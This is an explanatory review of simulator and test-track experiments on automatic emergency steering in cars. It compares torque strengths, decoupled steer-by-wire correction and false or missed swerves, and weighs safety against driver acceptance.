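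In Sieber's experiment, 64 people drove a real car on a test track at about 50 km/h while reading aloud sentences in small print from signs on the left. A dummy car slid out from the right until it was 0.6 m into their lane. The dummy came into view about 1.25 seconds before the car would have reached it, and the system acted 1.2 seconds before that point. One group had no help, and another felt a half-second tug of about 4.5 N·m as a hint to steer left. In the other three groups, the system steered the car along a path by applying torque to the wheel. One of these groups also heard a warning tone, and another had both the tone and stronger braking on one side of the car. The car also braked partially in every group that had help.

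Nobody hit the dummy, and all the drivers without help braked and steered left. The task was easier than Sieber had expected, because a car in the middle of the lane would have overlapped the dummy by less than 5 cm. About half of the drivers were already far enough to the left to miss it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the help prevents collisions, but it shows what happens when the driver and the system steer the same way.

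Drivers and the system worked together fairly well. With automatic steering but no tone, cars moved on average 9 cm less than the 57 cm the system aimed for, and their peak sideways acceleration was significantly lower than without help. With the tone, cars moved slightly further than the system intended, and every driver left at least 0.5 m between the car and the dummy, which drivers without help did significantly less often.

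Between 67% and 100% of the drivers in the three automatic groups noticed the steering, but only 20% to 33% said they had noticed it before the obstacle. More of them noticed the tone before the obstacle (60% in one group and 42% in the other), so a sound may be a better way to alert a distracted driver. The half-second tug worked poorly as a hint, since 71% of the drivers who noticed it thought the car was swerving automatically.

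These drivers most likely resisted less than those of Hesse and colleagues because they were going to steer anyway. Whether drivers steer depends heavily on the situation. In earlier experiments reviewed by Sieber, only 7% steered when a car ahead braked hard at around 140 km/h, but 92% did when they came over a crest at 90 km/h and found a rock on the road. In Sieber's own experiment with undistracted drivers and no help, 57 of 62 steered before reaching the dummy. When drivers are already steering, the system's torque adds to their movement. However, the speeds and sideways distances also differed between the German experiments, so the driver's intention may not be the only cause.

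Drivers can also prevent a collision by resisting the system. In a preliminary experiment with 48 undistracted drivers, Sieber's system tried to move the car 1 m to the left around the dummy. When the oncoming lane was clear, the cars moved that far on average. For half of the drivers, mock roadworks blocked the oncoming lane, and in the real car these drivers reduced the swerve enough to avoid hitting the roadworks.

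## An experiment with three strengths of steering help

Hesse and colleagues tried only one strength of steering help, and Iwano and colleagues tried several but collected no ratings. To find out how safety and drivers' opinions change together, researchers have to vary the strength and ask the same drivers what they think of each one.

*Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, the motorcycle study by Joseba Sarabia and colleagues at Tecnalia, a research centre in the Basque Country, compared system torque limits of 3, 6 and 12 N·m. Twenty-four people drove a simulator with each limit while watching the road and again while solving a puzzle, and rated every version straight after driving with it.

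### A motorcycle every 14 seconds

Sarabia and colleagues based the scenario on Spanish accident statistics. Between 75% and 80% of the country's road casualties occur on ordinary two-way roads with limits of up to 90 km/h. Vehicles leaving the road account for 40% of these, and frontal collisions for 27%. A driver who swerves around an oncoming motorcycle on such a road risks both kinds of accident.

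In the simulator, the car travels at 90 km/h under cruise control and meets eleven oncoming vehicles. Five of them, in an unpredictable order, have a motorcycle behind them that suddenly pulls out to overtake and enters the driver's lane. The motorcycle always appears at the same distance, so every driver has the same time to react. The driver has to pass it on the right, along the edge of the road. The run counts as off-road if more than half of the car's 2 m width goes over the edge of the lane.

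Each drive covered about 1.75 km, which takes 70 seconds at that speed, so the drivers met a motorcycle in their lane roughly every 14 seconds.

Attentive drivers watched the road and could move freely within their lane. Distracted drivers looked for differences between pictures on a touch screen, which they could not do while watching the road. They used the right hand for the puzzle and kept the left on the wheel, and a lane-centring system steered between emergencies. The two conditions therefore differed in more than attention, because distracted drivers also had one fewer hand on the wheel and a different system operating before the motorcycle appeared.

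The wheel vibrated after a crash or a road departure, so drivers knew when they had failed. Sarabia and colleagues assigned each person one of seven orders to spread the effects of practice across the versions, and everyone drove manually for a while before each new version. The 24 people were meant to provide 144 assisted drives, six each, but some recordings were lost to technical faults, leaving 131 drives with 651 motorcycles.

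### More torque, fewer crashes

Overall, drivers passed the motorcycle safely in 284 of the 651 events, or 44%. The shares below come from the counts for each condition.

| Driver | Maximum torque (N·m) | Motorcycles | Crash | Near miss | Off the road | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 3 | 102 | 22% | 26% | 6% | 46% |
| Attentive | 6 | 104 | 15% | 17% | 4% | 63% |
| Attentive | 12 | 105 | 7% | 16% | 5% | 72% |
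| Distracted | 3 | 110 | 81% | 18% | 0% | 1% |
| Distracted | 6 | 115 | 30% | 37% | 3% | 30% |
| Distracted | 12 | 115 | 17% | 29% | 3% | 51% |

Two of these figures differ from the published ones. Sarabia and colleagues write in their text that distracted drivers crashed in 82% of events at 3 N·m, but 89 crashes in 110 events is 81%. They also give 12 crashes for attentive drivers at 3 N·m, which leaves ten events unaccounted for. That number would have to be 22 to match their total of 188 crashes.

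Safe outcomes became more common with each increase in torque, whether or not the driver was watching the road, and distracted drivers gained the most. At 3 N·m, only one of the 110 motorcycles they encountered passed safely, and Sarabia and colleagues call such gentle help almost useless for distracted drivers.

The benefit of increasing steering help from 6 to 12 N·m depends on which outcome is counted. Among distracted drivers, going from 3 to 6 N·m cut crashes by 51 percentage points, and going from 6 to 12 N·m cut them by only another 12. Safe passes rose more evenly, by 29 points and then 21, because many would-be crashes became near misses at 6 N·m. That level could reasonably be enough if the only aim is to avoid contact, but the case for 12 N·m is stronger if a gap of under 0.2 m is also considered too close for a motorcyclist.

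### The system did better alone

Sarabia and colleagues also ran the scenario with nobody at the wheel, once at each strength. The system met five motorcycles each time and hit none of them. It passed all five safely at 6 and 12 N·m but had five near misses at 3 N·m.

At 3 N·m, the system could barely avoid the motorcycle by itself, and it crashed four times out of five when a distracted driver had one hand on the wheel. Even at 12 N·m, it passed safely only about half the time. The drivers' hands must have limited the swerve. It is unclear whether they pushed against it or merely held on, because Sarabia and colleagues don't report the torque that drivers applied. Hesse and colleagues saw drivers do both.

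With 3 N·m of help, attentive drivers passed safely in 46% of events and crashed in 22%. The system alone never did either at that strength. Some drivers evidently added the turn that the system was too weak to make, and others interfered with it. At 6 and 12 N·m, the system alone always kept a longer time to collision than it did with a driver, attentive or not.

This comparison somewhat overstates the system's ability. The system met five motorcycles at each strength, all appearing at the same distance, so the five events were nearly identical. Sarabia and colleagues had also chosen 6 N·m as the minimum torque that avoids the crash safely, so the perfect score at that strength is unsurprising. Because the simulated motorcycle always did the same thing, the experiment didn't test how the system would cope with one that it detected late or misidentified. Still, the gap between the system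 alone and the system with a driver is large enough that Sarabia and colleagues suggest decoupled steering, which would let the car swerve without wrenching the steering wheel.

### What unaided drivers could do

Every improvement in the table is a comparison between strengths of steering help. Measuring how much the help itself benefits drivers requires comparing the same drivers with and without it, and the study is weakest on that comparison.

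All the participants tried the scenario without steering help. Sarabia and colleagues report that all of them left the lane and lost control during the manoeuvre. They therefore didn't prioritise collecting more data, and left the unaided drives out of the analysis. They later describe this as crashes "at a frequency of 100%".

Their observations support a weaker claim. They acknowledge that they can't say every event ended in a crash or a lane departure, only that no driver kept control throughout a drive with six emergencies. If unaided drivers lost control in only half of the emergencies, independently each time, any one driver would have a 0.5⁶ chance, or 1.6%, of getting through all six, and there would be a 69% chance that none of the 24 managed it. So the result is compatible with a failure rate of 50% as well as 100%.

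A smaller experiment from the same laboratory included a comparison with unaided driving. In *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) put eight people in a dynamic simulator at 105 km/h, with a motorcycle again entering their lane. The torque limit was 3 N·m in normal driving and rose to 12 N·m when the predicted distance to the motorcycle fell below 50 m.

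| Eight-driver experiment | No steering help | Up to 12 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 72 | 81 |
| Crashes | 7 | 2 |
| Near misses | 28 | 16 |
| Complete road departures | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller excursions off the road | 41 | 22 |

Without steering help, these drivers hit the motorcycle in about 10% of events. With help, they hit it in about 2%, and one participant had both of those crashes. Help also roughly halved the share of near misses. But neither the distance between car and motorcycle (p = 0.14) nor the sideways deviation from the lane (p = 0.08) differed significantly, which is unsurprising with eight people.

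The 10% does not apply to the larger study, because the speed, the simulator and probably the timing differed. But it shows that unaided drivers can avoid a motorcycle in their lane, even at a higher speed. In the larger study, attentive drivers with the strongest help still crashed in 7% of events. That is an excellent result if the manoeuvre was as hard as Sarabia and colleagues describe. If it was about as hard as the one in the smaller experiment, the help achieved rather little.

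### Liked best at 6 N·m

After each drive, the participants filled in the nine-item acceptance questionnaire and rated the help for strength and safety on nine-point scales.

The drivers found the help more useful at 6 and 12 N·m than at 3. They were most satisfied with 6 N·m and least satisfied with 12, and they also disliked 3 N·m when distracted, because it did too little. Sarabia and colleagues conclude that 6 N·m is the best compromise. On the strength scale, the drivers judged 3 N·m too soft and 12 N·m too strong, and their ratings put the ideal somewhere between 3 and 6. That ideal is an interpolation, because the drivers tried only these three strengths. Sarabia and colleagues report no significance tests for the ratings.

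The drivers' sense of safety only loosely matched their actual safety. They felt about equally safe in four of the six conditions (all except 3 N·m when distracted and 12 N·m when attentive), although the crash rate in those four ranged from 15% to 30%. People who have just had five emergencies in 70 seconds probably can't notice that difference, since it amounts to less than one crash per drive.

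It is also uncertain why the drivers disliked 12 N·m, since this controller adds drag along with the pull. They steered with a racing wheel, and the same torque produces more force at the rim of a smaller wheel. If the racing wheel's radius was 0.16 m, for example, 12 N·m would have meant 75 N at the rim, compared with 63 N on a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m.

Participants in the eight-driver experiment viewed strong help more favourably. They rated driving with up to 12 N·m of help as significantly more useful than driving unaided (p = 0.02), and their satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.90). Some found the sudden intervention unpleasant or annoying but wanted it anyway, while others found it pleasant. The participants also tried a system that used up to 8 N·m to correct unsafe overtaking, and again rated it more useful, with no drop in satisfaction.

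These ratings don't contradict those of the larger study, because the drivers were comparing different things. The eight drivers found strong help no less pleasant than none, while the 24 preferred weaker help to strong help. Many of the 24 also told Sarabia and colleagues that they would rather have some help with the swerve than none, even if it felt too strong or uncomfortable.

The torque drivers will tolerate also depends on the task. Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Steering Control*, had 18 people try nine versions of lane-keeping help in a motorway simulation. The drivers found 3 N·m highly disturbing, and the best torque was 2.32 N·m, according to a model fitted to their satisfaction ratings. In the motorcycle study, the same 3 N·m was too weak. Drivers evidently judge the same pull differently when they are drifting slightly than when they are about to hit a motorcycle,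 so a preference measured in one situation can't set the limit for the other.

### How far to trust the comparison

The choice between 6 and 12 N·m depends on whether 12 is safer, and the published statistics don't settle that. Sarabia and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. The six conditions differed significantly in crashes, near misses and safe passes, but not in road departures. They had 131 drives but ran the test on only 21 observations, three to four per condition, and they don't explain how they arrived at 21.

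In pairwise follow-up tests, attentive drivers had significantly more safe passes than distracted ones at 3 and 6 N·m, but not at 12. Sarabia and colleagues see this as a sign that strong help makes the driver's attention matter less. The gap did shrink, from 45 percentage points at 3 N·m to 33 at 6 and 21 at 12, but 21 points is still a large difference, and a test with so few observations can easily miss it. Time to collision still differed significantly between attentive and distracted drivers at 12 N·m.

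The paper reports no direct test of 6 against 12 N·m, but the counts allow a rough one if every motorcycle is treated as an independent trial. For attentive drivers, a gap as large as that between 63% and 72% safe would arise by chance about one time in six even if the two strengths were equally good. For distracted drivers, the gap between 30% and 51% would arise by chance less than once in 500 times. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because each person supplied five events in a row and the events are therefore not independent. So 12 N·m very probably helps a distracted driver more than 6 N·m does, but its advantage for an attentive driver remains uncertain.

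Sarabia and colleagues recruited their participants from Tecnalia's premises. All had university degrees, nobody was over 59, and the average age was 36. They may have favoured a system that Tecnalia built, but that would tend to raise the ratings of all three strengths alike, so it matters less for the finding that 6 N·m did best. The narrow age range is a more serious limitation, because older or weaker drivers might find 12 N·m worse than these people did and might also resist it less.

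The repetition of emergencies is harder to dismiss. Sarabia and colleagues say that participants faced up to 21 emergencies, but 651 events among 24 people come to about 27 each, without counting the unaided drives. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (2013) points out that drivers who repeatedly meet the same emergency come to expect it and may no longer behave as they would on a real road. Ljung Aust, Engström and colleagues, in *Effects of forward collision warning, initial time headway and repeated scenario exposure*, found that repetition changed how fast drivers responded to a braking car ahead. The measured benefit of the collision warning they were testing also depended on how often drivers had already been through the scenario.

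The motorcycles appeared in random order, but the correct response was always to steer right. In *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, a simulator study of eye movements and steering, drivers who knew they would have to avoid whatever appeared usually began to steer before moving their eyes to it. When they couldn't predict whether to avoid it, they looked first. By the twentieth motorcycle, an attentive participant knew what to do as soon as they saw it. This preparation probably makes the results for attentive drivers too good at every strength of steering help. The repetition may also have taught people to let the wheel turn, which real drivers surprised by their first automatic swerve won't have learned.

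A simulator also doesn't frighten people as a road does. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* compared how participants reacted when a ball crossed the road in front of them. In a real car, all the bodily signs of stress the researchers were interested in rose, and they rose again the second time. In the simulator, almost none did. A driver who isn't afraid of the motorcycle feels little relief to offset an unpleasant pull, so simulator ratings may understate how much people would accept from a system that had just saved them. On the other hand, a frightened driver may grip the wheel harder, and the system would then need more torque to achieve the same swerve.

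Sarabia and colleagues planned to try the preferred strengths in a real car. Tecnalia's later work, *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026), put drivers in a real vehicle with a controller of the same type, but it dealt with lane departures and driver attentiveness, not emergency swerves.

### Disliked or unsafe

The safest strength was not the one people preferred, and Sarabia and colleagues offer an argument for each. Drivers won't use a system they dislike, and in this scenario driving unaided meant failure. But emergency swerves are rare in daily life, so drivers might care more about safety than about how the help feels.

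The first argument favours 6 N·m only if enough drivers would reject 12 N·m. If unaided drivers always crash, the results for distracted drivers imply that help at 12 N·m prevents 83 crashes in 100 emergencies and help at 6 N·m prevents 70. The stronger system then loses its advantage once about 15% of the drivers who would have kept the weaker one switch the stronger one off. If unaided drivers crash only half the time, that threshold rises to about 37%, because switching off leads to fewer extra crashes. The study did not estimate how many drivers would switch off the stronger system. Its participants rated the help but never had to decide whether to keep it.

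The argument from rarity fits how an emergency system works better than the ratings do. Participants felt the 12 N·m pull about once every 14 seconds, whereas a car owner might go years without feeling it, so dislike would have little chance to build up. The argument holds only if the system doesn't intervene when there is no emergency. A 12 N·m swerve for a motorcycle that isn't there would be just as unpleasant without preventing a collision, and the driver would have to overcome 63 N at the rim to correct it.

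## Letting the system overrule the driver

In the motorcycle study, even the strongest assistance had to turn the wheel against the driver's hands. Decoupled steering avoids this, but the driver still holds the wheel and expects the car to follow it.

### On the road, but into the pylons

Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues compared weak steering torque with decoupled correction in the same emergency in *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation* (2014). Thirty people drove a simulator at 50 km/h along a 6 m wide road and swerved left around a 20 m stretch of pylons. They could not start steering until they were 10 m from the pylons, about 0.7 seconds away. The pylons left 2 m of road free, and the car's wheels were 1.56 m apart, so drivers had 44 cm to spare.

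The system's only task was to keep the car on the road, and it did not help the driver avoid the pylons. It predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead. If that position was more than 2 m from the middle of the road, the system calculated a correction to the angle of the front wheels.

With advisory torque, a motor applied this correction as a pull on the steering wheel that drivers could resist. With decoupled correction, a computer added the correction directly to the driver's steering, and the driver felt no pull. For example, if the driver's steering called for 8 degrees to the left and the correction was 5 degrees to the right, the front wheels turned 3 degrees to the left. Drivers also did the swerve with both kinds of help at once and with neither.

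| Steering help | Runs that left the road | Runs that hit pylons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 29.5% |
| Advisory torque | 57.5% | 20.3% |
| Decoupled correction | 0.95% | 43.3% |
| Both | 0.48% | 44.4% |

Advisory torque changed how hard drivers pushed on the wheel, but it had no significant effect on the wheel's angle or the car's path. Drivers apparently compensated for the pull, which was very weak. Katzourakis and colleagues had limited its stiffness to 0.5 N·m/rad, less than half that of the 2005 Michigan spring. A correction equivalent to 100 degrees at the steering wheel would have produced only about 0.9 N·m, or less than 5 N at the rim of a wheel with a 0.19 m radius. The researchers had discarded stronger torque for comfort and safety after people in preliminary tests found it authoritarian. This result therefore isn't evidence against the 6 and 12 N·m torques that reduced crashes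 in the motorcycle study.

Decoupled correction almost eliminated road departures, because the system turned the front wheels back towards the road whatever the driver did, but drivers hit the pylons more often. Drivers normally swerve by turning the wheel left and then right by a similar amount. The decoupled system began turning the front wheels to the right before the driver did. Drivers who then turned right out of habit added their steering to the system's, which sent the car towards the pylons, and they had to steer left again.

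The measurements fit this account. The correlation between the size of a driver's turn to the left and the size of the turn to the right was 0.90 in magnitude without decoupling and 0.52 with it. Katzourakis and colleagues had explained how each version worked, and everyone had practised it at least six times, but the habit persisted. Adding advisory torque, so that drivers could feel which way the system was steering, didn't reduce the pylon hits either.

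Habit may only partly explain the pylon hits. Without decoupling, drivers went over the edge of the road in about half of their runs, which kept them away from the pylons. Once the system prevented this, an imprecise swerve could only err toward the pylons. A system that also steered away from the pylons might have prevented some of the hits, though it would have had only 44 cm of room.

If leaving the road and hitting a pylon are equally bad, decoupling was still safer overall. At least 57.5% of the runs with advisory torque included at least one of these failures, compared with at most 44.3% of those with decoupled correction, the upper limit if no run included both. On a real road, the safer system would depend on what was beside the road and what obstacles replaced the pylons. The comparison with unaided driving is less reliable because everyone drove unaided first and so had more practice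 when they drove with assistance.

Drivers' workload differed little between the versions. With decoupled correction, the average rating for effort fell from 12.7 to 10.5 and for time pressure from 11.9 to 9.5, apparently on a 20-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but practice could explain them. Drivers rated their performance about the same with every version, so they seem not to have noticed how much their mistakes had changed.

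### Half a second without the driver

Katzourakis and colleagues used decoupling to limit a swerve the driver had begun. A system can also use it to begin the swerve, and Bhardwaj and colleagues included a decoupled group in their Michigan experiment on emergency steering. Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues tried this approach with 45 people in a real car on a test track in *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (2014).

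Each person followed what they thought was a demonstration of new steering technology at 50 km/h. An obstacle then moved into half of their lane, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision. In two of the three groups, the car began to swerve 1.6 seconds before the projected impact. In the coupled group, the system applied torque to the steering wheel, and drivers could stop the swerve by resisting. In the decoupled group, the car ignored the driver's steering for 0.5 seconds. For the next 0.3 seconds, drivers could regain control by steering against the swerve, and after that control returned to them automatically.

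Hesse and colleagues report the results, along with those of a later simulator experiment at 100 km/h. Both experiments also included a false alarm, in which the car swerved for no reason. The researchers counted a false swerve as controlled if the car moved no more than 0.85 m sideways.

| Experiment | Steering help | Avoided the obstacle | Controlled the false swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | None | 0 of 15 | not tested |
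| Test track | Coupled | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track | Decoupled | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Simulator | None | 0 of 15 | not tested |
| Simulator | Decoupled | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

On the track, the coupled system moved the car only 9 cm further sideways than drivers managed alone. Drivers in both groups braked and didn't steer, so those with the system resisted its torque by holding the wheel straight. With decoupling, the same kind of swerve moved the car 1.31 m. But decoupling also removed the resistance that had protected the coupled drivers in the false alarm. The coupled drivers' cars moved 0.17 m, compared with 1.82 m in the decoupled group, although the researchers had reduced the speed to 30 km/h for safety.

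The simulator experiment was designed to keep the benefit and give control back sooner. On the track, drivers had turned the wheel less than 22 degrees against a justified swerve and more than 22 degrees against a false one. In the simulator, drivers therefore regained control as soon as they steered more than 22 degrees against the system. All of them did so during the false alarm, but they took about 0.7 seconds on average, during which the car travelled almost 20 m. The car moved 1.7 to 2.0 m sideways, far enough to leave its lane.

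Drivers could tell the two situations apart, since the cars moved about 3 m in the real emergency, but they couldn't do it quickly enough. Hesse and colleagues calculate that at 100 km/h the car would move more than 0.85 m even if the driver reacted within half a second. They doubt whether drivers can control a false emergency swerve at all.

Another option is to let the driver decide when the system may act. *Effectiveness and driver acceptance of a semi-autonomous forward obstacle collision avoidance system* (Itoh, Horikome and Inagaki, 2013) describes a system that turned the steering wheel by itself only when the driver braked without steering, on the assumption that a braking driver wanted to avoid the obstacle. In a simulator, the system improved safety in emergencies, and drivers found it acceptable. It suits the many drivers who brake and hold the wheel straight, but it can't help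 a driver who hasn't seen the obstacle.

### Who has the final say

Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, including Itoh and Inagaki, have spent years studying whether a system may refuse a driver's command, mostly during lane changes. In these studies, a driver starts to move into the next lane without noticing a car there, and the system tries to prevent a collision.

In a Japanese-language essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki (2018) describes two kinds of protection. "Soft protection" makes the wheel harder to turn, but a determined driver can still change lanes. "Hard protection" blocks any action the machine judges wrong. It can lock the steering wheel, or cancel the driver's steering and keep the car in its lane. Inagaki objects that hard protection works well only if the machine's judgement is always right. If a petrol tanker in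 front suddenly brakes, changing lanes may be the driver's only escape, and the system would block it.

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared a warning sound, soft protection and hard protection in a simulator. Hard protection prevented collisions better than soft protection did, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems.

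A system that cancels a lane change leaves the car where it was, while an emergency swerve throws it sideways. Drivers may be annoyed when the car won't change lanes, but they aren't startled in the same way, which may explain why this result differs from the dislike of 12 N·m in the motorcycle study.

Later experiments tested Inagaki's objection. Alzamili's (2020) Tsukuba thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, divided 48 people into two groups. When a driver in one group steered towards a car in the blind spot, the wheel became much harder to turn, its resistance rising from 1 to 9.6 N·m. In the other group, the system decoupled the steering and kept the car in its lane. Both groups also met hazards that the systems couldn't detect, and the drivers didn't know about this limitation. One hazard was a car approaching fast from behind.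 In another, a motorcycle in the blind spot triggered the system, and then the car in front stopped so abruptly that the driver had to steer around it.

| Collisions in 48 events | Stiff wheel | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard the system could detect: with a car alongside | 6 | 0 |
| Hazard the system could detect: with the car in front | 1 | 3 |
| Hazard the system couldn't detect: with a car alongside | 23 | 20 |
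| Hazard the system couldn't detect: with the car in front | 9 | 20 |

Decoupling prevented every side collision it was designed for. But in situations it wasn't designed for, drivers with decoupled steering hit the car in front more than twice as often as drivers with a stiff wheel. They also braked later and turned the wheel further. Alzamili suggests that the automatic action distracted them, because the wheel no longer matched the car's direction. Drivers were more willing to use decoupling than the stiff wheel when the system could detect the hazard, and less willing when it couldn't.

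In a second experiment, Alzamili widened the range of hazards that the systems could detect and added an adaptive system. It stiffened the wheel if the driver could see any part of the other car, and decoupled the steering only if the car was hidden in the blind spot. Four groups of ten drivers each met four hazards. *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Muslim (the same person as Alzamili) and Itoh, reports that in the 40 events in each condition, drivers collided 27 times without help, 10 times with the stiff wheel, 5 times with the adaptive system and never with decoupling.

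Drivers nevertheless trusted the adaptive system significantly more than the decoupled one, and rated it most acceptable overall. These ratings should be read with caution because the simulator didn't signal collisions, so drivers could judge how each system felt and whether it seemed to act sensibly, but not how often it had failed. Drivers who had felt the five collisions might have accepted less control to avoid them.

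In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) had 42 people drive once a week for a month, first without help and then three times with the adaptive system. They counted an event as a crash if the time to collision fell below one second. There were 77 crashes in 168 events in the first week, then 26 after drivers had read two pages about the system, 8 after they had studied an illustrated manual, and none after practical training. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of training from those of repeated driving.

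Trust and acceptance rose in the third week and fell in the fourth, although drivers had no crashes and felt they understood the system better than ever. Muslim and Itoh attribute the change to drivers' growing understanding. The fourth-week drop was only borderline significant (p = 0.0501).

Even after training, 21 events were near misses, with a time to collision between one and two seconds. Eighteen of them involved a car in the blind spot, the only case in which the system decoupled the steering. Muslim and Itoh point out that drivers still controlled the speed then, so the system could overrule their steering but not fully control the outcome.

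### Steer-by-wire in production

A car can decouple the driver in these ways only if it has steer-by-wire, which replaces the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels with electrical signals. Infiniti sold such a system about a decade ago but kept a mechanical link as a back-up, according to Auto Express. Electrek reports that Tesla was the first to mass-produce steer-by-wire, in the Cybertruck, and that Lexus offers it as an option on the RZ 450e. ZF supplies it for Nio's ET9, Electric Cars Report wrote in February 2025.

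Mercedes joined them in 2026 with the EQS. Autorevue's *Steer-by-Wire* (2026) lists the option at €3,000 in Austria, including rear-wheel steering. The steering wheel turns only 170 degrees from end to end. If the electronics fail completely, the rear wheels and the brakes on individual wheels can help steer the car. Peugeot plans to follow with the next 208, and Auto Bild's *Gaga oder genial?* describes driving a test car fitted with the system.

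Mercedes promotes steer-by-wire for easier parking, less vibration in the wheel, and better stability and agility. Autorevue's list of uses does not include overruling the driver in an emergency. It is unclear whether Tesla, Lexus or Nio use steer-by-wire for that purpose. The hardware would allow it, but manufacturers have to satisfy rules on how easily a driver can override steering assistance.

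Hesse and colleagues noted in 2013 that drivers can't control a false swerve while decoupled, so the system would have to be extremely reliable. They also asked whether the law allows a car to decouple its driver, and who would be liable for an accident if it did.

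## When the system steers the wrong way

A system that keeps drivers from spoiling a correct swerve also keeps them from stopping a mistaken one. On the German test track, drivers with coupled steering controlled every false swerve but hit every real obstacle, while decoupling almost reversed both results. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested strongly coupled, weakly coupled and decoupled systems. They also tested a second kind of fault, in which the system fails to steer when it should.

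### A fault in the last drive

Bhardwaj and colleagues divided 48 people aged 20 to 30 into three groups of 16. Everyone drove a simulator at a constant 60 km/h on a two-way road with lanes 4 m wide. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came out from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, about one second (17 m) ahead of the car. The system then steered left around it, brought the car back to its lane and asked the driver to take over by pressing a red button.

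The weakly coupled system had a stiffness of 5.96 N·m/rad and the strongly coupled one 18.46 N·m/rad. If the target angle were 40 degrees, a driver holding the wheel straight would have to resist about 4 N·m from the weak system and 13 N·m from the strong one, or 22 N and 68 N at the rim of a wheel with a 0.19 m radius. In the decoupled group, the wheel still turned with the weak system's torque, so drivers could feel the swerve, but their steering did not change the car's path.

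The experimenters told the participants that the system would always switch on and help them. It did so for two obstacles in practice and eight in the first nine drives. In the tenth drive it failed without warning. For half of each group it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half it steered into oncoming traffic although the lane was clear.

| Collisions | Weakly coupled | Strongly coupled | Decoupled |
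|---|---|---|---|
| System works | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| System fails to act | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| System steers into oncoming traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When the system worked, drivers had fewer collisions the more authority it had, and all differences between groups were statistically significant. When it steered into oncoming traffic, weak coupling led to fewer collisions than strong coupling (p = 0.035) or decoupling (p = 0.007).

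The eight collisions with decoupled steering were inevitable, since those drivers could not change the car's path. The seven with strong coupling are more informative, because those drivers could in principle have overridden the system. They reported recognising the mistake but finding it hard to overpower the system in time. They had little room, since a car 2.1 m wide in the middle of a 4 m lane is only 95 cm from the centre line.

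Bhardwaj and colleagues think surprise made this worse. A driver who sees an obstacle is probably watching to make sure the system reacts, and so is ready to intervene. In an empty lane, the driver has no reason to expect a swerve, so they react later and have to push harder.

Some drivers in the strongly coupled group also found the change from manual to automatic steering sudden and uncomfortable, and felt that the system was too strong and aggressive. A few of them overshot the edge of the road while avoiding an obstacle. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that these drivers first fought the system and then, once they saw the obstacle, let go while it was still pulling.

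### When the system does nothing

A system that fails to act applies no torque, so in that last drive all three groups should have been steering the same ordinary car. Any difference between the groups must have come from what they had learned to expect in the earlier drives. The decoupled drivers said they had relied on the system, and they reacted very late or not at all.

With eight drivers per group, the difference between six collisions and two could easily be luck, though it looks like the result of that reliance. If both groups were equally likely to collide, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in eight, and the overall test found no significant difference (p = 0.147). Bhardwaj and colleagues had also expected decoupled drivers to take longer to press the button and resume driving after a normal swerve, but those drivers did not.

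The weakly coupled group hit 25% of the obstacles when the system did nothing (two of eight) and 23% when it worked. Eight events are too few to give a reliable rate, but weak help may have prevented hardly any collisions. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that drove without help throughout.

### A hint about the direction

In the German simulator experiment with up to 9.9 N·m of torque, Hesse and colleagues also tested a false swerve. The system steered left at 100 km/h on a straight, clear lane with oncoming traffic beside it. All 30 drivers had experienced a justified swerve in an earlier drive.

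Three of the ten drivers who had no warning controlled the false swerve, judged by the same 0.85 m limit as on the test track. One of the ten who heard a beep first did so, as did six of the ten who first felt two short tugs to the left. The cars moved 0.84 m on average after the tugs, compared with 1.36 m after the beep. Hesse and colleagues had expected the tugs to help by showing drivers which way the car was about to go, so they could prepare to steer against it.

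If the tugs and the beep were equally useful, a gap as large as six against one would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The tugs also did slightly better than the beep in the real emergency. Extra torque helps only when the system is right, but a directional hint may help drivers both follow a correct swerve and stop a wrong one, which would make such hints worth testing with larger groups.

### How often would the system have to be wrong?

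The Michigan results allow a rough calculation of when weak coupling is safer. In 100 justified swerves, weak coupling would lead to 18 more collisions than strong coupling (22.7 against 4.7). In 100 swerves into oncoming traffic, it would lead to 50 fewer (37.5 against 87.5). The two effects cancel out when the system makes one wrong swerve for every 2.8 justified ones, which means that 26% of its swerves are wrong:

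18 / (18 + 50) = 0.26

The same calculation works for a system that fails to act, except that the percentage then refers to the emergencies it misses. The last row assumes that both faults are equally common.

| Type of fault | Weak coupling beats strong coupling above | Weak coupling beats decoupling above |
|---|---|---|
| Steers into oncoming traffic | 26% | 27% |
| Fails to act | 42% | 31% |
| Both equally often | 32% | 29% |

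These thresholds are imprecise because the fault results come from eight drivers per group. If one more driver had crashed with weak coupling and one fewer with strong coupling, the 26% would become 42%. The opposite change in each group would make it 19%.

The calculation also treats all collisions as equally bad. At 60 km/h, a head-on crash with a moving car is likely to be worse for the driver than hitting a stationary obstacle, although the obstacle may be a pedestrian. Counting a head-on crash as twice as bad lowers the threshold from 26% to 15%.

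However, the experiment put an oncoming vehicle in the way of every wrong swerve. On a quiet road, most wrong swerves would not meet another vehicle. If only one in ten wrong swerves led into another vehicle's path and the rest were harmless, strong coupling would be safer as long as fewer than 78% of swerves were wrong.

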